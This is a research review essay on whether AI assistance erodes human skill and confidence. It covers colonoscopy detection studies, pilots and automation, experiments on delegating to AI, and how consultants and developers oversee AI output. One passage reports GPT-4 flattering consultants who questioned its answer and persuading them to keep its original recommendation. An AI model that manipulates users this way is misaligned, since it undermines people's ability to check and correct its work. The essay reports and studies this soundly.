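During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors miss about a quarter of them in a single examination, according to *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some never come into view, and others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them. AI can help with the second problem. A neural network analyses the live picture and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth,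 and the doctor decides whether it is one and whether to remove it. The doctor still steers the camera and looks for growths, so the AI takes over only part of the detection.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance at colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Association of Physician Adenoma Detection Rates with Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer*, Schottinger, Jensen and colleagues (2022) followed 735,396 American patients whose colonoscopies had found no cancer. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer and a 5% lower risk of dying from it. If the detection rate itself causes the difference, a fall of 6 points would raise the risk of cancer by about 20% (1/0.97⁶ is 1.20). The absolute risk is small, at two or three cases per 10,000 patients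 a year.

A fall in adenoma detection rate (ADR) may matter most for doctors whose rate is already low. In a study of 789 Polish doctors, a rise in ADR was associated with fewer cancers in patients only when the doctor had started below 26% (Healio, *Improved physician ADR from a baseline of less than 26%*, 2025).

### A fall in detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how 19 doctors performed without AI after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. For a randomised trial, the AI switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, and the study used the dates when it was off.

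In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In roughly the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (range 0.53 to 0.89).

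Lenharo (2026) writes in *Nature*'s news report *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". This claim is too strong because the study had no comparison group of doctors without AI, and many other things changed at the same time.

On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients in the main comparison were slightly younger and more often men. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the result, but the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. They didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come, or how long the doctors had spent withdrawing the camera, and doctors who hurried would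 have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

The largest falls also came where the rate had been highest. One centre's rate fell 12 points from 39.7%. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. An unusually high rate over three months is partly luck, so it will tend to be lower in the next three months even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large falls at the best centres.

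The days with AI provide another clue. On those days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, still fewer than before AI arrived. Yet AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7% in an analysis of 44 randomised trials that Zhou (2025) cites in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. If the later Polish patients had been as likely to have adenomas as the earlier ones, one would expect AI to have pushed the rate above 28.4%. They may simply have had fewer. Another possibility is that the doctors became worse at searching and the AI made up for about half of the loss. (AI doesn't help everywhere, either. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026) reports no reliable gain in the detection rate among doctors who already found adenomas often.)

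Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second reading. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because the unaided doctors used for comparison had already lost skill from using AI. Zhou replies that this suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. But the uncertainty is about three per 100 in either direction, so there could still have been a serious drop in detection.

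If the fall was real, it may have happened because the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, perhaps because they were waiting for the AI's boxes to appear. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, since the doctors had decades of experience, only three months had passed, and they were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI.

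In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer the less worrying interpretation that doctors may move their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole lining. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off to maintain the skill of spotting growths. But the Polish doctors already had regular days without AI, so either such practice isn't enough or the fall had another cause. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors say their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

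### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori et al., 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven were less experienced. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

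The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the lining, whether or not it is an adenoma. This measure needs no laboratory test, but it leaves out the smallest growths, and doctors judge the size by eye. With AI, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among less experienced doctors but did not reliably change among experienced ones. The table compares the first and last phases with the Polish result. The last column converts each range of odds ratios into percentage points.

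| | Before AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio (range) | Change the range allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Loss of 2 to 11 points |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | Loss of 5 to gain of 2 |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | Loss of 5 to gain of 7 |

For example, a rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76 gives odds of 0.30, or a rate of 23%, about 5 points lower. The conversion is rough and the two countries' measures differ, but a loss of 2 to 5 points among experienced doctors would fit both studies. The gap between the studies' odds ratios could also be due to chance (p is about 0.07). So the Norwegian result makes a loss as large as 6 points less likely, but it doesn't show that the doctors kept all of their skill. By Schottinger and colleagues'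 figures, a 5-point loss in adenoma detection would be associated with about 16% more cancers.

The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker than it looks. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and the other four did almost 90% of the group's total. These four already had higher detection rates, which is why the raw rate rose by more than 4 points while the odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, barely changed.

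That odds ratio does not adjust for differences between patients. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors' patients were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Older patients have more polyps, and patients with that disease had fewer in this study, so both changes would have raised the detection rate and could have hidden a loss of skill. The mix of patients changed less for the experienced doctors.

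The fixed order is also a problem because the less experienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first on average, and they would probably have improved over that time anyway. Ordinary learning could have cancelled out a loss of skill from using AI, or the AI may have made no difference. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI was no longer available, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would fit a lapse of attention better than forgetting, but a phase of 100 colonoscopies is too long to show it. If doctors did badly in their first week without AI and then recovered, the average would hide most of the dip.

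### Doctors who learned with AI

A small study by Orzeszko and colleagues suggests that doctors who learn with AI from the start can still learn to search without it. At one Polish centre, three doctors trained with AI and three without it, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did without AI after training, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%.

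The researchers think the boxes worked like a second observer. Even false alarms may have helped, because trainees had to look again and decide for themselves. Unlike the students who copied a chatbot's answers, these trainees had to judge everything the AI pointed out.

The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who weren't randomly assigned to their training. Some may have had better mentors or more talent. Orzeszko and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three could easily differ by 5 points even if AI had no effect. The reported uncertainty range of 2.9 to 7.6 points ignores differences between doctors and is therefore much too narrow.

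### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airlines automated much of a pilot's work decades before hospitals had AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots had spent about three-quarters of their flying time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and keeps track of the aircraft's position.

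The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the aids off. During the arrival phase, pilots flying with all the aids off strayed from an assigned altitude on five of 48 occasions, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not reliable.

Without the flight management computer, however, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Most could still operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing. The researchers also disabled the warning system and gave the pilots a faulty altimeter. All 16 noticed something was wrong, but 12 still followed the instrument away from their assigned altitude.

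Bainbridge had expected operators to lose both their handling skill and their working knowledge. These pilots' handling held up better than she feared, but their trouble with navigation and faults fits her account. (Budzyń and his co-authors, in their reply to the letters, cite a later study as evidence that pilots' manual skills do decline.)

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no comparison group, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. A 1971 study they describe provides better evidence of forgetting. Researchers trained pilots to a set standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up, but their cognitive skills had declined. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots can keep following the route in their heads while the computer flies.

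Casner and colleagues therefore asked the pilots, roughly every two minutes, what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time with all the aids off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (r = 0.76).

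The researchers suggest that pilots who stay mentally engaged with the automation keep their skills. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation between engagement and navigation skill could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause is also uncertain, because pilots who are weaker at navigation may find it harder to follow what the computer is doing, and their attention may wander as a result. To test the idea, researchers would need to assign some pilots to follow the route actively, for instance by working out each step before the computer takes it, and compare their unaided navigation with that of other pilots months later.

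### A trial that could settle the medical question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in a random order. This would solve the problem of the fixed order in Norway. But if AI does lasting harm, doctors who start with it will still be affected when they work without it. It would be safer to randomly assign clinics to get AI either now or a year later. A change in the patients or a suspended screening programme would then affect both groups.

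Such a trial could be ethical because it isn't clear that patients lose anything by waiting. Zhou notes that a 2025 American guideline made no recommendation for or against AI in colonoscopy because its effect on cancer and deaths was so uncertain.

All the doctors would first work without AI for several months to establish a baseline. Both groups would then have regular days without it, with patients assigned to those days at random. The clinics would record adenomas, advanced adenomas and withdrawal times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 23.4%, the researchers would need about 1,200 unaided colonoscopies in each group. For a fall of 3 points, they would need about 3,400. They would need more than this in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be alike. For the same reason, the trial should include many doctors rather than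 many patients from a few doctors.

The doctors could also watch the same recorded colonoscopies, with known adenomas, at the start and end of the year. If they still recognised the adenomas on video but found fewer in patients, the problem would be how they search. After the year, the first group could stop using AI and take the same tests in the first week and again three months later, which would show whether any loss of skill goes away by itself.

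## Self-efficacy and confidence: surveys and experiments

A doctor or pilot can lose skill without noticing, or lose confidence while keeping the skill. Tests without the AI measure people's skill but not their confidence in it. Delegating to an AI might lower that confidence, and low confidence might also lead people to delegate more. In either case, a survey would show that people who rely heavily on AI are less confident, but not which came first.

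### Editing AI output and feeling confident

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation* (2026), Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral student at Middlesex University in England, had 1,923 working adults in the United States and Canada use AI on ten simulated work tasks. The tasks included planning a salary negotiation and interpreting ambiguous data. According to AfroTech's *Study Finds More Reliance on GenAI Is Linked to Lower Confidence*, participants could use any language model and edit its output as much as they liked. They reported how much they had relied on the AI, whether they had changed its output significantly, how confident they were in their own reasoning, and how much the work felt like their own.

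Across the tasks, 58% of participants agreed that "AI did most of the thinking", according to a press release from ID Quotient (2026), the company Baldeo runs. That figure doesn't describe workers in general, because Baldeo used LinkedIn and professional networks to recruit people who already used AI at work, and nobody's real salary depended on the negotiation plan. The news article *Letting AI Do Your Work Erodes Your Confidence* reports that participants were most likely to hand over all the thinking when planning or ordering steps, and pushed back far more when a task concerned their own experiences or character.

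People who edited, questioned or rejected the AI's suggestions were more confident in their own reasoning than those who accepted them with little change. The American Psychological Association (2026), which published the study, summarised this by saying that heavy reliance "can erode confidence in independent thinking". In the press release, Baldeo said that the active users reported greater confidence "because of tool usage". The study can't establish either claim. It compared AI users with one another, so a low rating means that someone was less confident than other participants, not that their own confidence had fallen.

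Confidence may lead people to edit more, rather than the reverse. Senior workers overrode the AI more often than entry-level workers and were also more confident, and their experience could explain both. Suppose 100 experienced workers rate their confidence at 6 out of 7, 100 newcomers rate theirs at 4, and editing has no effect on confidence. If 70 of the experienced workers and 30 of the newcomers edit, average confidence will be 5.4 among those who edit and 4.6 among those who don't. Baldeo accepts that confidence can affect editing, and describes a loop in which people who are unsure of themselves defer to the AI and then become less sure.

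Participants also self-reported how much they edited, according to *Speed vs. Depth*, another news article on the study. People who like to think of themselves as independent may overstate both their editing and their confidence, which would produce the same correlation. Comparing the final texts with the AI's output would have been a better measure of who had edited.

The press release and these news reports describe ratings of confidence in one's own reasoning, and neither mentions a validated self-efficacy scale. Confidence in one's reasoning is much broader than what Bandura recommended asking about. A person might doubt her reasoning in general but be sure she can plan a salary negotiation. The study therefore provides little evidence about which tasks people thought they could still do alone.

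### Surveys of workers and students

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. Those with more confidence in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at a task reported putting in more.

The first result could reflect good judgement, because people are probably most confident in AI on routine tasks, where its output needs less checking. The second result resembles Baldeo's and has the same weakness, which is that people may misjudge how hard they thought. The event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues help to check this, because the researchers had removed important steps from the AI's plans. In the second experiment, people who were more confident in their own planning included more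 of the missing steps. But this was equally true of people who had no AI plan, so it probably reflects planning skill rather than closer scrutiny of the AI.

Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI tools more often had weaker critical thinking skills, especially if they were young. Dolan (2025) describes cognitive offloading as the main reason. But Gerlich didn't assign anyone to use AI, so the link may also arise because people who find critical thinking difficult turn to AI more often.

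Confidence can go with less thinking. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about three habits in coursework: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and weighing evidence and alternatives. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less of all three. This disengagement was more likely among students who had higher computer self-efficacy, enjoyed technology for its own sake, or were more willing to take risks. Earlier experience with AI didn't make it less likely.

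This result may not contradict the surveys of workers, though it seems to, because computer self-efficacy is a belief about using computers, not about solving the coursework. The two beliefs could have opposite effects. A student has more reason to hand over a physics problem if she is sure she can get a good answer out of a chatbot, and less if she is sure she can solve it herself.

Choudhuri and colleagues set out to study lasting effects on students' habits, and they interpret their results as a possible cycle in which routine use weakens those habits and leads to more reliance. Their statistical model assumes that trust leads to use and that use reduces engagement. The survey data fit that order, but they might also fit the reverse, in which students who never cared much why a method works are more willing to let an AI apply it. Researchers would need to follow students from before they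 began using AI, or randomly assign who uses it, to tell which order is right.

### When researchers decide who gets the AI

The second experiment by Colombatto and colleagues comes close to a direct test of whether using AI changes self-efficacy. In it, 300 people each planned four events, such as a dinner party or a camping trip. Everyone planned the first and last events alone. For the second and third, the researchers gave 146 randomly chosen participants an AI's plan, which they could use or ignore. Participants rated their confidence in planning each event from 1 to 7, both before and after they planned it.

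People rated their confidence in tackling a new event before the first and last events. Their confidence fell slightly, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, so having an AI's help with two plans made no detectable difference to it. However, people who had just had the AI may have expected to have it again, which could have kept their ratings up. Two plans are also very little exposure compared with months of daily use.

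Colombatto and colleagues nevertheless conclude that receiving advice increases people's confidence in themselves on the event at hand. Their results support something narrower. After the assisted events, average self-confidence was the same in both groups, once the analysis allowed for how confident people had been beforehand. What differed was how closely the later ratings followed the earlier ones:

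later confidence = 0.79 × earlier confidence (without the AI's plan)

later confidence = 0.68 × earlier confidence (with the AI's plan)

Both ratings are in standard deviations from the average. Someone who started one standard deviation below average would end at −0.68 with the plan instead of −0.79 without it, while someone who started one standard deviation above would end at 0.68 instead of 0.79. The AI seems to have slightly narrowed the gap between confident and unconfident planners rather than raising everyone's confidence, and the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

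In the first experiment, 200 participants chose whether to see the AI's plan. Those who declined it became more confident in their own planning than those who accepted it. People who rejected AI output in Baldeo's study were also more confident. When the researchers assigned people to work without the AI, that advantage disappeared. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people who turn down help may gain confidence from finding that they can manage, or may want to justify their decision. Either way, the confidence depended on having made the choice, so employers shouldn't expect the same benefit from taking the AI away.

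Other experiments have measured how well people think they did on a task, which is easily confused with self-efficacy. Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident in their answers when they had an assistant, even though it was often wrong. People with AI scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone but overestimated their scores by a wide margin, Dolan reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (2025). Most of them consulted the AI only once per problem, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The researchers think such brief exchanges may give people too few clues about how well they are doing. They suggest requiring several prompts or having the AI ask users to explain their reasoning, but the experiment tested neither.

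People who overestimate their score on a task done with AI don't necessarily overestimate what they could do alone, but they may take some of the credit for the AI's contribution. Colombatto and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated their own knowledge more highly after searching the internet, apparently because they mistook what they had found for something they knew. If the same happens with AI, heavy use could raise self-efficacy while skill declines. Baldeo's results suggest the opposite, that people who delegate a lot feel less capable. Both could be true, since people may notice the AI's contribution when it did most of the work on a long plan but not when it supplied a single fact.

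People may also judge their ability by comparing themselves with AI, as they would with a colleague. *Does artificial intelligence cause artificial confidence?* (2026) treats generative AI as a new "social referent" for such comparisons. On that view, seeing an AI's output could change how capable people feel, even if they delegate nothing to it.

A few experiments suggest that a person's role affects their self-efficacy, but they don't all favour an active role. Spitzer and Holstein cite work by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI passed some cases to people instead of the other way round. This raised people's self-efficacy, which improved their performance and satisfaction. A later study by Westphal and colleagues found that this kind of arrangement particularly helped people who were weaker at processing visual information. But in the experiment with contrastive explanations, answering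 first made people feel less competent. Seeing one's own answer corrected can be discouraging. Among the trainee snowshoe inspectors, the AI's role made little difference to how competent people felt.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to either edit an AI's work or accept it, then compared their self-efficacy before and after. Colombatto and colleagues came closest. They assigned the advice at random and asked about confidence before and after, but everyone who received a plan was free to copy or ignore it. It is therefore still unknown whether editing an AI's work builds people's belief in their own ability.

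### Do people who doubt themselves delegate more?

An older idea in automation research is that people hand over control when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray (1994) studied this with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to the automation, and found that both trust and self-confidence influenced that choice.

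Confidence in one's own planning and confidence in the AI also predicted whether participants in the first event-planning experiment asked for the AI's plan, which they did on 81% of events. Compared with people of average confidence in their own planning, those one standard deviation above average had less than a fifth of the odds of asking. For confidence in the AI, the same difference was associated with about five times the odds. Once people had the plan, the two beliefs made only a small difference to how closely they followed it. Confidence may influence whether people consult a chatbot more than how they use its answer.

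The study by Biswas and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and the University of Göttingen, followed people's decisions about delegating to AI over time. Each of 240 American adults did ten problems in each of three tasks, for which the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy: finding grammatical errors (30%), planning a day's travel (60%), and answering questions about pictures (90%). On each problem, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next problem right and how confident they were in their own ability to do the task correctly. The second rating is close to a measure of self-efficacy.

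Biswas and colleagues conclude that delegation depends "primarily" on beliefs about the AI's accuracy "rather than self-confidence". Their own figures show a much smaller difference. When they included both ratings in one model, it gave

log-odds of delegating = 1.92 × belief in the AI − 1.54 × self-confidence + other terms

where each rating runs from 0 to 1 and the other terms allow for the task and its timing. Take someone who has a 30% chance of delegating. If her rating of the AI rises by 10 points, the chance goes up to about 34%. If her confidence in herself rises by 10 points instead, it goes down to about 27%. Given the uncertainty in both estimates, the difference in strength could easily be due to chance. The paper's introduction also says that self-confidence did not predict delegation once beliefs about the AI were taken into account, but the results show that it clearly did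 (p < 0.001).

People were slow to learn how good the AI was. After seeing whether it was right, they changed their rating of it by only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, prescribes. They also carried their impressions from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy at answering questions about pictures shows little about its grammar. Someone who finished one task rating the AI at 90% would start the next about 12 points higher than someone who had finished at 50%. So even people who judge their own ability well may delegate too much after a good experience with the AI on a different task.

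Spitzer and Holstein found a larger role for people's views of themselves. Their 240 participants judged whether particular Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. They first rated how capable they and the AI were at this task in general, using an established three-item scale. Then, for each of twelve cases, they rated how well suited they and the AI were to that case and decided whether to delegate it. They got no feedback and never saw the AI's answers.

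People's general beliefs carried over into individual cases. Without extra information, those whose general self-efficacy was 10 points higher rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on individual cases. On average, people's ratings of themselves on individual cases matched their general ratings, but they rated the AI about 10 points higher on individual cases than in general. Spitzer and Holstein call this "AI optimism" and say that people overestimated the AI, but that doesn't follow, because the case-by-case ratings of the AI averaged between 68% and 75% across the groups and the AI was right 77% of the time. The ratings also measured how "well suited" the AI was, which isn't the same as its chance of being right.

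The researchers randomly gave some participants information about incomes in the data, about where the AI was more and less accurate, or both. The table shows how much delegation changed when people rated themselves or the AI higher on a particular case than in general. The figures are changes in the log-odds of delegating, with the paper's main effects and interactions added together. Negative figures mean less delegation.

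| Information people had | Higher rating of oneself | Higher rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.1 | +1.1 |
| Incomes in the data | −4.6 | +2.0 |
| The AI's accuracy | −4.2 | +3.3 |
| Both | −3.7 | +2.3 |

Without extra information, a change in how people rated themselves had almost three times the effect of a comparable change in how they rated the AI. With information about the AI's accuracy, the two effects were much closer. People may rely mainly on their sense of their own ability when they know little about the AI, and give their view of the AI more weight once they have evidence about it. This could explain why the Delft study, whose participants saw after every problem whether the AI had been right, found roughly equal effects, although the studies used different tasks and measures. However, a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, cited by Colombatto and colleagues, found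 that self-confidence mattered more than confidence in the AI even though people gained experience with it.

These results fit the idea that people with little confidence delegate more, which could then leave them with less practice. But none of the researchers randomly varied people's self-confidence. In Spitzer and Holstein's experiment, people rated themselves and chose whether to delegate at the same stage, so some may have decided first and given ratings to match. The model also used only the difference between a person's rating on a case and their general rating. Someone who rated a case 80 against a general rating of 90 therefore counted as less confident than someone who rated it 60 against a general rating of 50. The table therefore shows when a given person delegates, but not whether people with low self-efficacy delegate more than others.

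When people rated themselves higher on a case than usual, the final decision was also more likely to be wrong. This effect was much smaller than the effect on delegation, and Spitzer and Holstein take this gap as a sign that people delegate for the wrong reasons. Some of the gap is unavoidable, however, because who decides a case matters only if the person and the AI would answer differently. If people were right 70% of the time alone, the AI was right 77% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on only about 39% of cases. The direction of the effect is more worrying, because people kept the cases on which they felt unusually capable, and that feeling was a poor guide to whether they should keep them.

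## Observation of people working with and overseeing AI

Outside experiments, people usually decide for themselves how much of a task to hand to an AI and how closely to check the result. Researchers can study these choices by watching or interviewing them.

### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

In a December 2025 working paper, Randazzo and colleagues studied how 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands deserved investment. The consultants had to base their choice on interview notes and business data and defend it in a memo to the chief executive. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that the researchers recorded the consultants' exchanges with the AI and interviewed them afterwards.

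*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups of consultants, sorted by who had decided what needed doing and who had decided how to do it.

| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Used the AI for | Every stage, with much back-and-forth | Chosen subtasks | The whole task |
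| Who decided what to do | The person | The person | The AI |
| Who decided how to do it | Largely the AI | The person | The AI |
| Correct recommendation | Less often than centaurs | Most often | Less often than centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of the memo | About the same as centaurs | About the same as cyborgs | Lowest |
| Skills gained, according to the researchers | Working with AI | Business analysis | None |

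One centaur asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into a single prompt. 44% of self-automators submitted the AI's output unchanged and the rest made only superficial edits, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. So about one consultant in eight submitted the AI's output unedited, even though they knew researchers were studying them.

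These differences would not be visible from the edits alone. Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg who argues with the AI at length and then accepts its last version can look the same in the data as a self-automator who accepts its first.

### Why the centaurs were more accurate

The task favoured people who relied less on the AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with the same company, kind of task and number of AI users. Its designers wanted a task that GPT-4 would get wrong without a lot of human guidance. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Consultants without AI chose the right brand 84% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had GPT-4 and 60% for those who also had training in how to use it.

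On such a task, people who do the analysis themselves have an obvious advantage. The ranking might differ where the AI is usually right. In another part of the same experiment, consultants developed a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4 well. Graders gave those with AI about 5.8 out of 10 and those without it 4.4. Candelon and colleagues advise companies to encourage centaur behaviour when accuracy matters most, but one task built to mislead the AI can't support such a general rule. There were also only about 34 centaurs, so their accuracy is uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points in either direction.

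Ability could explain both how people worked and how well they did. A strong analyst has less need to hand over the analysis and is more likely to get it right with any tool. Every consultant in the experiment first did a similar task without AI, so the researchers could have checked this by comparing cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators who started at the same level. The published summaries mention no such comparison.

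The training is another possible influence. Candelon and colleagues write that all participants had the same instructions about working with the AI. If this is the same experiment, however, about half of them had watched videos and read documents on how to use it effectively. Training of that kind might well turn people into cyborgs. (The trained group's lower accuracy could be due to chance, with p about 0.08.)

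### What the consultants learned

Candelon and colleagues say that centaurs "deepened their domain expertise", that cyborgs developed expertise in using AI and maintained their business knowledge, and that self-automators developed neither kind of expertise. According to the summaries, these claims rest on the recorded exchanges and the interviews. The summaries don't mention a later test without the AI.

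The records show what people had a chance to learn, but not whether they learned it. A centaur who asks for a formula may remember it next month or may have to ask again. The consultants with AI spent an average of only about half an hour on the task, which is very little time to deepen expertise they use every day. Cyborgs tried many ways of prompting the AI, but they may not have got better at it in that time.

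The claim about self-automators is the most plausible, because in several experiments people who copied an AI's answers learned little. Candelon and colleagues also warn that companies "may be inadvertently hollowing out" their expertise, but a single task can't show that anyone's skills declined.

### Staying busy without checking

Some cyborgs questioned the AI and still chose the wrong brand. In a related study, the same research group examined 72 consultants who had tried to check GPT-4's recommendation by questioning it in the chat. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes the 4,339 prompts and GPT-4's replies. When a consultant raised a doubt, GPT-4 typically gave more figures to support its original answer. If the consultant persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion, then added a wider range of arguments.

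The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat. This makes sense whether or not the model's persistence changed anyone's mind, because consultants who ask the AI to justify its answer get more material from the source they are trying to check. The logs are not enough to tell whether consultants would have chosen better if GPT-4 had stopped defending its answers, and newer models may respond differently when users question them.

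People can also keep prompting and approving without thinking about the content. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI (eight students and four professionals) before running the programming experiment with planted defects. One interviewee described long conversations with a coding agent in which their own replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix what hadn't worked. Several interviewees judged the agent's work only by whether the program seemed to run.

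Some interviewees deliberately checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or when the AI had done well before. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, for example when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. The interviewees also rejected simple signs of careless use. A short prompt, for example, could be lazy or could come from someone who knew exactly what to ask for.

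The experiment that followed had 36 participants. The researchers had recruited 44 people, but six took part in a pilot and two had incomplete sessions. To see where checking failed, the researchers traced what participants did in the 71 tasks where the automatic checks missed a defect.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the automatic checks required | 65 |
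| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 fixed by another route |

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a gym member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work, might not expose this error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only general checks. In five others, they had a result on the screen that revealed the error but didn't realise what it meant.

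Participants recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first. This was not because they checked more often, since they went beyond the required checks in about 92% of tasks in both rounds. A manager who counted tests or messages would have seen no improvement.

Eye tracking showed that, overall, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they caught a defect than when they missed one. But among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, their eyes settled on more points per minute when they caught the defect.

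Programming knowledge seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds more widely, the cyborgs' practice at working with AI may do little to help them catch its mistakes, and overseers who lose the underlying skill would struggle to make up for it with experience of using AI.

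### Where professional developers put their effort

Short laboratory tasks leave out much of what professionals do before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews that a Microsoft team held in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, most of them experienced, who used agents at work. It found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

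The developers rarely watched the agent work. Instead, many broke large jobs into small pieces, agreed on a plan for each and sometimes wrote the most important lines themselves. This is active oversight, because they had to judge what the agent should do before seeing its output. Using small pieces also made watching less necessary, since the agent finished each one quickly.

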